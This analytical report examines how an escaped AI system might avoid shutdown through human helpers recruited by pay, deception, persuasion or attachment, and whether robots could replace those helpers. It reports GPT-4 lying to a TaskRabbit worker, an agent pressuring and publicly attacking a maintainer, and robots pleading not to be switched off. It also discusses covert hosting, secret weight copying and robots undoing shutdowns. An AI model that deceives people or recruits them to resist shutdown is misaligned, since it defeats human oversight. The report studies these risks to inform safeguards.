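Officials can order a shutdown, but technicians, landlords and guards have to carry it out, and some of them might help the AI system instead. A human helper is a person who acts in the physical or legal world for an AI system, knowingly or not. A helper could rent a server in their own name, pass an identity check or leave a machine running after an order to switch it off. Karnofsky's argument that AIs could protect themselves through allies depends on there being enough of these people.

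An AI system could gain a helper through pay, deception, persuasion or attachment. These overlap, since a deceived worker is usually paid too, but what would make a helper stop depends on which of them led the person to help.

| Route | Why the person helps | What would probably end the help |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Earns money from it | The payments stop, or the legal risk becomes too great |
| Deception | Misunderstands who is asking, or what for | Someone tells the person the truth |
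| Persuasion | Agrees with the AI system's arguments | Someone answers the arguments, or their effect fades |
| Attachment | Cares about the AI system | Possibly nothing, since the person already knows what it is |

### Experiments on persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is the most thorough. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and rated it again. The conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

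The researchers tried hard to help the human persuaders compete with the AI. They offered the best persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. Most of them later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could see what the AI would have written in their place.

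| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they shifted views | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI models' average. Of the participants who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

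Because survey answers are easy to change, the fourth experiment measured how much money people would give. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

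These experiments are strong evidence that AI can out-argue experts in text, but weaker evidence that it could recruit people to protect it. Participants could lose at most £1 that they had just earned, and the AI asked them to do something most people admire. Someone who hid a stolen model from the police would risk prison. The experiments also measured average effects, while an escaped AI would need only a few unusually willing people.

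The effects mostly wore off. After 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on participants' views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. This fading would not matter if an AI needed someone to plug in a cable once, but a person who had to host a server for a year would need repeated persuasion, which an AI in regular contact with them could provide.

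The AI models normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Operators who keep a suspect model running in isolation to study it could partly protect against persuasion by limiting how much it writes to each employee. It might still argue as well as a champion debater, so they should also require several people to approve any change to its isolation.

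Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI has to reach people before it can persuade them, and that many platforms verify their users' identities. Their participants had also volunteered for paid online studies. A data center technician who received a long message from an unknown sender might not spend 14 minutes on it.

### Robots that asked to stay on

Other researchers have tested whether people will switch off a machine that asks them not to. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students in Germany, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week of activities and played a question game with it, while an experimenter in another room secretly controlled what it said. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off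 if they liked. The robot begged about half of them not to and said it was scared.

Of the 43 people who heard the robot's plea, 13 left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no plea. With so few participants, the true share who would leave it on after a plea could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 45%. Those who switched it off waited 10 seconds on average after a plea and about 5 seconds without one. A friendlier conversation beforehand did not significantly affect whether people switched it off.

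The 14 people who left the robot on could each give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Three thought the choice was up to them, two hoped it would continue the interaction, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the plea.

Leaving the robot on did no harm, and nobody had ordered the participants to switch it off. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, addressed the second weakness. At the start, they told 106 students in Hungary to switch off a Nao robot after finishing a task with it. When each student was about to do so, the robot said it was afraid of the dark and asked to stay on. This time, 35 of the students (33%) left it on. The share did not differ significantly between students who had supervised the robot, worked with it as an equal or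 only talked to it.

The two results are similar, but the later experiment is not a full replication because every participant heard the plea, and some of the 35 might have left the robot on without it. The 35 also included people who told the experimenter they did not know what to do. The experimenter assured them that switching off the robot would not harm it, and the description of the procedure suggests that they then switched it off. If so, the plea caused a delay that one sentence from a person in charge could end. A data center manager could likewise repeat a shutdown order, but even a short delay might help an AI that had almost finished copying its weights.

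People may hesitate to switch off a robot and still do it. Őrsi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants were told that switching off a robot would erase its memory and personality. All of them switched it off, but they took almost three times as long if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable.

People can react emotionally even to a machine that never speaks. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws while an industrial robot arm appeared to watch them, and then switched it off. When all the motors stopped at once, most students described the arm as if it had died. When it folded up slowly first, most said that it had gone to sleep. The experiment did not test whether people would refuse to shut a machine down. A technician at a circuit breaker would also see much less to sympathize with, because a rack of servers neither moves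 nor talks.

### Agents that hire people

The simplest way for an AI system to get human help is to pay for it, and some AI agents already do. RentAHuman, a website launched in early February 2026, lets agents search for people by skill, location and price, then post a task and pay for the result. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), the platform claims that more than 776,000 people have signed up. The tasks have been small, such as checking that a shop's address exists or holding up a sign for a photo.

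Far fewer people seem to have worked through RentAHuman than have signed up. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports that when the site claimed more than 70,000 workers, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles, and about 70 agents were using it. A $40 post office pickup attracted 30 applicants, but nobody had completed it. A later article, *AI Agents Are Now Hiring Humans*, puts registrations at more than 300,000 but says only 13% of users had connected the kind of cryptocurrency wallet used for payment. That would be about 39,000 people. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter's attempt to find work on the site, which earned nothing.

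None of these figures is a count of completed jobs, and the first two articles are weak sources. Still, with 30 applicants for one errand, there seem to have been too few real tasks rather than too few people willing to work for an AI. The company's own profile at Y Combinator, a startup investor, describes more recent projects, including a laundromat with an AI manager and data collection for robotics companies, but doesn't say how many people they employed.

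JURIST notes that the agents on RentAHuman usually work for a company or developer who connected them to the site. The authorities could question that owner if a task looked suspicious. An escaped agent would have no such owner unless it used someone else's account or found a person willing to open one.

On 1 April 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an agent called Luna. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It did not always disclose that it was an AI. Moneywise reports that one of the people Luna hired said he had been wary because of AI recruitment scams, but he took the job.

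Strangers will accept regular work from an AI manager such as Luna, but Andon Labs made this much easier than it would be for a rogue system. Fortune (2026) reports that the company formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay and legal protections. People also had to sign the shop's lease and approve large purchases. Workers had good reason to trust this arrangement, because an identifiable company would pay them even if Luna failed.

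Working for an AI did not make the staff loyal to it either. In August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, though Bernama's *AI Store Manager Recommends Firing 1st Human Employee In San Francisco* (2026) reports that it did so only after Andon Labs prompted it to look up its own attendance policy. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers called having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting". At a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, another agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that the baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

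These employees helped the agents by correcting their mistakes and keeping the businesses running. But they were doing ordinary jobs, and nothing in their behavior suggests they would have stopped the company from switching the agents off.

### Deception and pressure

The best-known example of an AI deceiving a worker comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. It described a test by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

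Researchers had helped GPT-4 with parts of the task, so the episode doesn't show that the model could recruit people by itself. But a short lie was enough to get a small favor from the worker, who lost nothing by helping. Deception could also get an AI much more valuable help. In the Brown white paper's example, a firm keeps paying for the machines that run a criminal agent because the agent gives it false logs.

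Open pressure has been less successful in the few known cases. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent pressured a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept into a program, but the maintainer refused. Outside of testing, in February 2026, an agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the graphics library Matplotlib, after he rejected its code. He still did not accept the code, and he described the episode publicly.

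Maintainers are unusually hard to recruit in this way because reviewing suspicious requests is part of their work and they lose little by refusing. Two refusals are too few to establish how often such pressure fails, and an agent that many people turned down might need only one who gave in. Shambaugh's response does show that a failed attempt can make later ones harder, since his account warned other maintainers.

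### The protests over GPT-4o

Attachment is harder to create in a short experiment, but OpenAI has encountered it twice. On 7 August 2025 it released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, and many users protested online. Some had lost a tool that suited their work, while others described losing a friend or partner. Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman said paying customers would get GPT-4o back, and they soon did.

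OpenAI tried again on 29 January 2026, announcing that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users were choosing the model each day by then, though given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested and signed petitions again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. It said it had used the earlier complaints to improve the personality of its newer models and give users more control over it.

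The first protest shows that users can get a withdrawn model restored without any help from the model. Users pressed OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back, and the company had commercial reasons to listen. The second protest shows that such support can shrink once people have had several months to adopt a substitute, but they would not have that time in an emergency shutdown.

Neither withdrawal was a response to an imminent danger, so OpenAI could restore the model at little apparent risk. A company or government with evidence that a model was dangerous would have a much better reason to ignore the protests. Some users attached to the model might not believe the evidence, though, especially if officials had to keep part of it secret.

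The protesters are known mainly for posts, petitions and canceled subscriptions, none of which would stop a technician from switching off a server. An employee who was attached to an AI system could do more. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He published conversations with it, tried to find it a lawyer and lost his job. He is not known to have copied the model or interfered with the machines that ran it. But his case shows that a person with inside access can take an AI's side despite serious personal consequences, even when the system is much less capable than those of 2026.

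### From an errand to defending a server

Helping an AI system could mean anything from collecting a parcel to defending a server against the police. People run errands for strangers every day, and these are usually legal. Hosting an escaped model is more demanding, because it takes money, equipment and secrecy over a long period. Physically resisting the police is more demanding still, and nobody is known to have done it for an AI system.

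The closest known case to secret hosting involved people instead of AI. From 2020 to 2023, Christina Chapman kept laptops running at her home in Arizona so that North Korean workers could pretend to be in the United States. The workers used stolen or borrowed identities to get remote jobs at 309 American companies. Federal agents seized more than 90 laptops from her home in October 2023, and a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025.

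Chapman did this for pay for about three years, far longer than an escaped AI would need to set up another copy. An AI with money could plausibly find someone to host its hardware too. But once the agents arrived with a search warrant, they took the machines. A paid host might delay a shutdown by less than an hour, compared with the couple of days that Hitler's guards and friends gained him in 1923.

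A host would therefore be most useful to an AI before anyone knew where to look. The single copy in the earlier hardware example needs 32 chips and 48 kilowatts, which is too much power for most homes but could be supplied in a small commercial building. A tenant who signed the lease and paid the electricity bill would make the copy take longer to detect. This requires much less commitment than fighting the police, so experiments on whether people would make sacrifices for an AI may underestimate how much help it could get.

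At a known data center, numbers favor the people trying to shut the system down. Suppose that each person able to cut the power would refuse with probability 1/3, about the share who left the robots on. If there were three such people and they decided independently, the chance that all of them refused would be

(1/3)^3 = 1/27, or about 4%.

With ten people it would be about 1 in 59,000. An AI that wanted help to escape has the opposite advantage, because one helper could be enough. If each of 20 employees had only a 1% chance of helping, the chance that at least one did would be

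1 − 0.99^20 = 18%.

These probabilities are invented, and real employees' decisions would not be independent because employees influence one another. The comparison still suggests that a developer should worry more about one employee secretly copying the weights than about the whole staff refusing to switch off the machines. Requiring two people to approve any transfer of the weights would reduce the risk of secret copying. Letting any of several people cut the power would reduce the risk of a failed shutdown, but would also make accidental or malicious shutdowns more likely.

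### What limits recruitment

Money is an obstacle for an AI with no legal owner because banks, like cloud providers, check who their customers are. Cryptocurrency avoids some of these checks, but workers usually face others when they exchange it for ordinary money. A human helper could open accounts in their own name, so the first willing person would be much more valuable than later ones. If the authorities then froze those accounts, anyone helping only for pay would soon have a reason to stop.

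Legal liability deters people who understand what they are doing. The US law against hiding fugitives covers only people, so it would not apply to someone who hid a model. Other laws might apply. Knowingly receiving stolen trade secrets, which could include a company's model weights, carries a sentence of up to ten years, and forcibly interfering with a search warrant carries up to three. A helper could also be guilty of assisting the AI's computer crimes if prosecutors could identify a person responsible for them.

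Most of these offenses require knowledge or intent, so a deceived worker might have committed no crime, and the threat of prison cannot deter someone who believes the job is legitimate. In an emergency, officials could tell landlords and hosting companies what they were hosting. Anyone who had been deceived would then have good reason to stop, and those who continued could no longer claim ignorance.

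An AI that recruits people also risks exposure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 of the people it approaches would knowingly help, and 1 in 100 would report it to someone able to act. The chance that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01) = 9%.

If only 1 person in 10,000 would report it, the chance rises to 91%. So it matters a great deal whether people recognize such an approach and know whom to tell. Barnett and colleagues list protected channels for whistleblowers as one of the measures for halting dangerous AI, and say these measures face no technological obstacles. The channels they propose are for insiders at AI projects, but a cloud company or hiring website could give its workers something similar.

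People who agree to help an AI can later change their minds. If each helper has a 2% chance each month of exposing the AI, a group of 10 has a 30% chance of keeping the secret for six months (0.98^60), and a group of two has a 78% chance (0.98^12). A small hidden operation could therefore survive for some time, but a large conspiracy probably could not. The calculation applies only to people who know they have a secret. Someone who thinks an ordinary company hired them has nothing to expose until they learn otherwise.

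### Public support for shutting AI down

Polls suggest that people who helped an AI system stay running would be acting against majority opinion. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes toward AI and other minds, 63% of US adults supported banning AI that is smarter than humans. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, 60% of British adults supported outlawing smarter-than-human AI, and 75% wanted a ban on systems that could escape their environments.

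Answers to these questions are only indirect evidence of support for shutdown powers. People can easily support a ban on a machine that nobody uses yet, but the GPT-4o protests began when people lost something they already had. Respondents also did not have to weigh the danger against interrupted banking or hospital services. A campaign group commissioned the British poll and may have chosen questions that favored its position.

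The Sentience Institute's survey also found a minority who might sympathize with an AI facing shutdown. One in five respondents thought some AI was already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. Most of them might not break the law to protect one, and 69% of all respondents wanted to ban sentient AI. Still, a promise to preserve the weights, which the AI Kill Switch Act would require anyway, might make a shutdown more acceptable to people who regard it as a death. It could also reassure customers who fear permanently losing a useful model to a false alarm.

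## Whether robots could replace the human operators

The people an AI system depends on may quit, refuse to help or report it. Robots that could do the same work would remove that risk. Replacing the staff of a large data center, usually a few hundred people at most, would not be enough, because people also produce the spare parts and electricity the site needs, and the new chips it will eventually need. As of 2026, no AI system had machines that could take over all this work, and forecasters disagree by decades about when one might.

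### How many robots there are

A humanoid robot has arms, a torso and usually legs, so it could in principle use the doors, stairs and tools that people use. Market research firms estimate how many of these robots manufacturers ship. The figures in the table come from TechNode (2026), CGTN (2026), WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) and IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026, in Chinese).

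| Period | Humanoid robots shipped worldwide | Research firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 13,000 | Omdia |
| 2025 | about 18,000 | IDC |
| January–June 2026 | about 19,100 | Smart Analytics Global |
| January–June 2026 | more than 22,000 | Counterpoint |
| January–September 2026 | more than 38,000 | Counterpoint |

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing rapidly on any count, though manufacturers disagree about which robots to include. The Chinese company Unitree objects to counting its rival Agibot's wheeled robots, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Smart Analytics Global found that shipments in the first half of 2026 were 3.7 times those of a year earlier. Agibot alone had built 20,000 robots by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The average price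 of Unitree's humanoids fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000), according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*.

Few of these robots do anything like the work that keeps an AI system running. By Counterpoint's count, 33.6% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, 27% into research and data collection, and 19% into guiding visitors. Manufacturing took 12.8% and logistics 4.9%, or about 3,900 robots together. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%, which matches Counterpoint's figures if entertainment and guide robots count as commercial. In December Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse deployments as proofs of concept.

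### Working hours and success rates

A robot can replace a technician only if it doesn't need constant attention from one. The obvious measure is the average number of working hours between failures, but humanoid manufacturers do not appear to publish it. iFactory's *How Humanoid Robots Are Transforming Manufacturing Operations (2026 Guide)* (2026), which is weak evidence because it comes from a software vendor, says Figure's robots ran for more than 1,250 hours during 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina. That is about 26 hours a week, or less per robot if several shared the work, and we can't tell from it how often they stopped. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes a more informative measure that Agibot proposed in October 2026. It multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work autonomously and by their output relative to a benchmark.

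Heat limits some robots more than breakdowns do. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) cites an analyst's estimate that Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it has to cool down for 10, so it would work 33% to 60% of the time. An earlier version had to cool down for at least half an hour after carrying a light box for five minutes. The G1 is a cheap robot, so better ones may overheat less. Batteries also limit how long robots can work. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* reports that most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while factory shifts last 8 to 12 hours.

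Factories need very reliable machines because one stoppage can halt a whole production line. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* points out that a factory running 99% of the time still loses about five hours a month, and each minute can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Data centers can tolerate less reliable machines because most failed servers can wait a day for repair while the others keep working. A slow robot that often had to recharge might therefore be good enough.

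Success rates vary widely with the task. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 household tasks, such as opening doors and peeling an orange. Within four months the startup Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them. Its researchers had first guided a robot through each task many times by hand, including 176 successful attempts at turning a sock inside out. Even then, the robot succeeded only 52% of the time and usually took 4 to 10 times as long as a person. Holson published a harder list in January 2026, and more than seven months later nobody seemed to have announced solving any of its tasks.

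Robots do much better at one narrow job in a fixed place. According to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*, two of Xiaomi's robots installed nuts on a car assembly line with 90.2% success during a three-hour run. IIoT World reports a success rate above 99.9% for Agibot's robots at a tablet factory, where they load tablets into a testing station. The first source is weak and the second repeats the manufacturer's claim, but the gap between the two rates would matter a great deal in repair work. If a repair took ten steps and each succeeded independently, a robot would complete

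0.902^10 = 36% of repairs at the lower rate, and 0.999^10 = 99% at the higher rate.

A technician also has to deal with faults that nobody has seen before. Robots are starting to learn new tasks faster, which could help. In August 2026 the startup Generalist said its latest model could learn a task from one human demonstration, and Skild AI soon made a similar claim for tasks of up to ten minutes. These are the companies' own results, and neither shows that a robot could diagnose a fault by itself.

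### Remote operation and autonomy

Some robots that look autonomous have a person controlling them. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in October 2024, while human operators apparently guided them remotely. TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* notes that other companies have also presented robots as autonomous when they relied on people. Robot makers use remote operation to collect training data, and some delivery companies pay workers in low-wage countries to supervise small fleets of partly autonomous vehicles. An Agibot representative, quoted in University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*, said robots could not yet run fully on their own at scale because the companies lacked enough data.

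An AI system that uses remotely operated robots still depends on human workers, though they may be in a country whose authorities have no interest in the shutdown. The workers can still refuse, and cutting the building's network connection stops the robots. Neither control would work on an autonomous robot whose software ran on the robot itself or on servers in the same building.

An AI system capable enough to do a remote operator's job could take over robots that people already control remotely. In an early sign of this, Astra, an OpenAI language model that its developers did not design for robots, taught itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. Painting is much less demanding than replacing a power unit, but the model was able to use an existing arm.

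### Robots in data centers and chip factories

Meta is testing robots on some of the tasks its data center technicians do. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which summarizes reporting by WIRED, a pair of two-armed robots has been practicing cable swaps in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. A separate robotic arm is learning to turn servers off and on again. At a site in Ohio, other machines remove components and put them back, which can fix a loose connection.

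The robots are slower than the technicians and work under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that they cannot do the dense cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are among the machines AI companies most want. Its inventory robots sometimes get stuck on cables, and their cameras cannot tell a red warning light from a green one. Helen Oleynikova, who runs another robotics company, told WIRED that the industry had "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution". Still, one Meta worker thought successful cable-swapping robots could eventually remove up to 80% of the workload in some jobs.

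Data Center Dynamics reports that Google has also tested robots, including for handling hard drives. Other sites already use simpler machines. Jacobs's *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* describes four-legged robots that patrol data centers, looking for intruders, leaks and overheating equipment. Novva, a data center company, uses several in Utah. One manufacturer says the robots support human guards rather than replace them. A patrol robot could warn an AI system that the police had arrived, but it works as a moving camera and would not keep them out.

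The repair robots could interfere with a shutdown more directly. If an AI system controlled a robot that could restart servers, it might undo a technician's manual shutdown. Operators could prevent this fairly easily by keeping the main circuit breakers in a locked room that no robot could enter. They should decide this before installing the robots, since redesigning an occupied building is expensive.

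There is much less public evidence about chip factories. In modern factories, overhead vehicles already carry silicon wafers between machines, but there seems to be no published figure for how much of the remaining work people do. In the interview with Cotra and Lee, Timothy B. Lee said he would expect machines to do most of the routine work already, and he thought people were still needed mainly when something broke. If he is right, the share of tasks automated would overstate how well a factory could run without people, because a factory that was 99% automated could still stop at the first fault if nobody was there to fix it.

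### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra of METR has proposed a milestone called self-sufficient AI. It would be reached when a population of AI systems, together with their machines, could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

Such a population would first need robots to maintain the existing power plants, grid and data centers, as well as one another. It could grow at first by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit onto the same chips. Eventually it would need more chips. Robots would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines, which contain thousands of specialized parts. They would also have to build more data centers and power plants. Over longer periods, the population would need substitutes for materials that ran out and protection against rare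 disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

The milestone depends on both what AI can do and what people install. An AI might be able to run a power plant but have no robots at any plant. Cotra expects such gaps to close within a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers have strong commercial reasons to automate and face little regulation.

In January 2026 she thought a self-sufficient population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

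Lee's main reason is that physical machines have repeatedly spread more slowly than their early success suggested. Six years before the interview, he wrote about Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company grew, but its robots are still uncommon. Self-driving taxis took a similar course. In 2015, the head of Google's project hoped his 11-year-old son would never need a driving license. About a decade later, the project's successor, Waymo, operated in only 11 cities.

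These examples are a good reason to distrust a forecast based on demonstrations. They are weaker evidence about AI that can do engineering better than people, which Cotra expects to speed things up. Delivery robots and driverless taxis were developed without millions of expert AI systems working on their faults. Waymo also expanded slowly partly because it used public roads and faced legal opposition, while a company can automate its own mine or factory without the public's cooperation.

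### Hands and touch

Lee doubts that current robots can handle objects well enough. A human hand moves precisely and has many touch sensors, so a person can pick up something fragile without crushing it. The interviewer, Clara Collier, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors needed to record what a skilled hand feels. Others reply that robots can use different sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar to detect what their cameras miss.

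The best robot hands now match or exceed a human hand's dexterity, according to the Hindustan Times article. But a person can find a single grain of sand by touch, and Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, says in the article that robot hands still cannot match the sensitivity of a human hand.

How much robots' poor dexterity matters depends on whether people redesign the work. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if the world's machines had bigger knobs. Data centers would be among the easier places to redesign, since a single company often chooses the racks, the cables and the robots. Redesigning every mine and power plant would take far longer.

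### Repairs

Lee is at least as worried about durability. He imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory. Agility Robotics found that after thousands of steps, a flexing circuit board made some of its robots lose the use of a leg whenever they crouched and regain it when they stood up.

An example with invented numbers shows why the time between repairs matters so much for containment. Suppose there are 100 million robots, each repair takes a person four hours, and a technician works 2,000 hours a year. If the robots need repair every week, they need

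100,000,000 × 52 × 4 / 2,000 = 10.4 million technicians.

If robots needed repair once a year, 200,000 technicians would be enough. Robots that broke down weekly would make an AI system depend on more people in some ways, unless robots could also do the repairs.

In *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead of reality*, Jacobs quotes a McKinsey partner's estimate that only about $20 of every $100 spent on deploying robots pays for the robot, while the rest pays for safety systems that protect people nearby. A self-sufficient AI would have no people to protect, so it could save much of that money, but it would still have to replace worn motors and broken wires.

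### Unwritten knowledge

Much of what chip factory workers know is not written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings particular machines need, and nobody else does.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge, because whoever automates chip production can sell many more chips. She also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error. Lee isn't sure that factories without people would produce chips much faster, but he agrees that companies will try to automate the profitable tasks.

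Cotra's first reply is plausible because companies already pay to record physical work. Asimov, a San Francisco startup, pays people to wear sensors while they do their jobs, and sometimes covers the whole salary of a worker whose skills it finds interesting. Her second reply assumes a level of intelligence that nobody has demonstrated. Trial and error is also slow when each experiment takes weeks of wafer processing. An AI that had taken over a chip factory would probably have plenty of time, though, because its existing chips would keep working while it learned.

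### Brains or bodies

These disputes stem from a disagreement about what limits robots. Cotra thinks the main bottleneck is the software that controls them. If she is right, a better model could make tens of thousands of existing robots useful almost at once. Lee thinks the bodies also fall short, in which case manufacturers would have to design and build new ones first.

Remote operation provides a rough test, because a person does the thinking for the robot. Tesla's robots could serve drinks when people controlled them, even though their own software couldn't do the job, which supports Cotra. But in 2025, when researchers from Stanford and Simon Fraser University had a humanoid copy a person's movements, its motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes. Better software could not have removed that problem entirely, which supports Lee. This evidence suggests that better software would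 let robots do many short tasks, but that they would still need better bodies to work long shifts and last for years.

Cotra also thinks AI might become self-sufficient without humanoid robots, because superhuman AI systems could direct laboratory research and create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find a way, though it might take decades. These machines do not exist, so nobody has measurements that could settle the question. Because of this possibility, slow progress in humanoid robots is only partly reassuring.

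### Doubling the number of robots

If robots can build robots, production could grow much faster than it does in an ordinary industry. Forethought calls this an "industrial explosion". In its first stage, AI directs human workers and makes them more productive. In the second, robots replace the workers, and factories can produce more robots and factories without human labor. In the third, very small machines do the manufacturing.

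The speed depends mostly on how often production doubles. Start with a yearly output of 10,000 robots, and let it double every year. After n years the output is

10,000 × 2^n

and it reaches 100 million when 2^n = 10,000, or n = 13.3. If it doubles every six months, it takes half as long, about 6.6 years. A hundred million robots a year would be roughly as many as the number of motor vehicles the world makes. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a robot with all the necessary human abilities to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired ones, so even yearly doubling fits his estimate. He and Cotra differ mainly about when the count should start.

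Actual output is already past the starting point. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 shipments in 2026.

| Output doubles every | From 10,000 a year to 100 million | From 50,000 a year to 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.6 years | 5.5 years |
| 12 months | 13.3 years | 11 years |
| 16 months | 17.7 years | 14.6 years |

Growth in early 2026 was close to the fastest rate in the table, but market researchers don't expect it to last. Gizmochina (2026) reports Omdia's forecast of nearly 2.6 million humanoids a year by 2035, and Smart Analytics Global expects half a million by 2030. Both forecasts imply doubling about every 16 months. Research firms can badly overestimate or underestimate a young industry, but new products often triple their sales while those sales are tiny and grow more slowly later.

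When asked whether he would extrapolate a steady doubling, Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once a good design is in production, but he did not think repairability would improve as predictably. He also said that a rapid increase in the number of humanoids, even unimpressive ones, would suggest he was wrong. The tripling of shipments in 2026 is some evidence of such an increase, though most of the robots are used to entertain people or collect data, which weakens it.

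Annual output also differs from the number of robots in use. If production doubles every year and robots last many years, the number in use is about twice the latest year's output. If each robot lasts only a year, the number in use never exceeds the latest year's output. Much of the production of short-lived robots would go to replacing those that wear out.

### Why people could lose their hold earlier

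Human workers could lose much of their power over an AI system long before it became self-sufficient. Specialists could stop a system that needs them by refusing to work, but workers would have less power over a system that could hire almost anyone and tell them what to do.

Cotra suggested a milestone for this, in which an AI directs the physical work of a group of unskilled people step by step through cameras and earpieces they wear. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it, but many already accept instructions from software at work, and some have taken jobs under an AI manager. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, Cotra said AI systems that outperformed the best human experts at remote work could probably use human labor to build robots for themselves. They might then control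 enough machines to produce more chips and robots within a year or two. This resembles the first stage of the industrial explosion that Forethought describes, and the workers' cooperation would be most valuable to the AI just before robots could replace them.

Data center work may already be moving in this direction. A Meta worker, quoted in Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres*, said the company wanted "smart hands", meaning people who could follow an AI's instructions. This is one employee's complaint, and Meta says it needs more skilled workers. But a technician who only follows instructions is easier to replace, and might not notice that an instruction served the AI instead of the employer.

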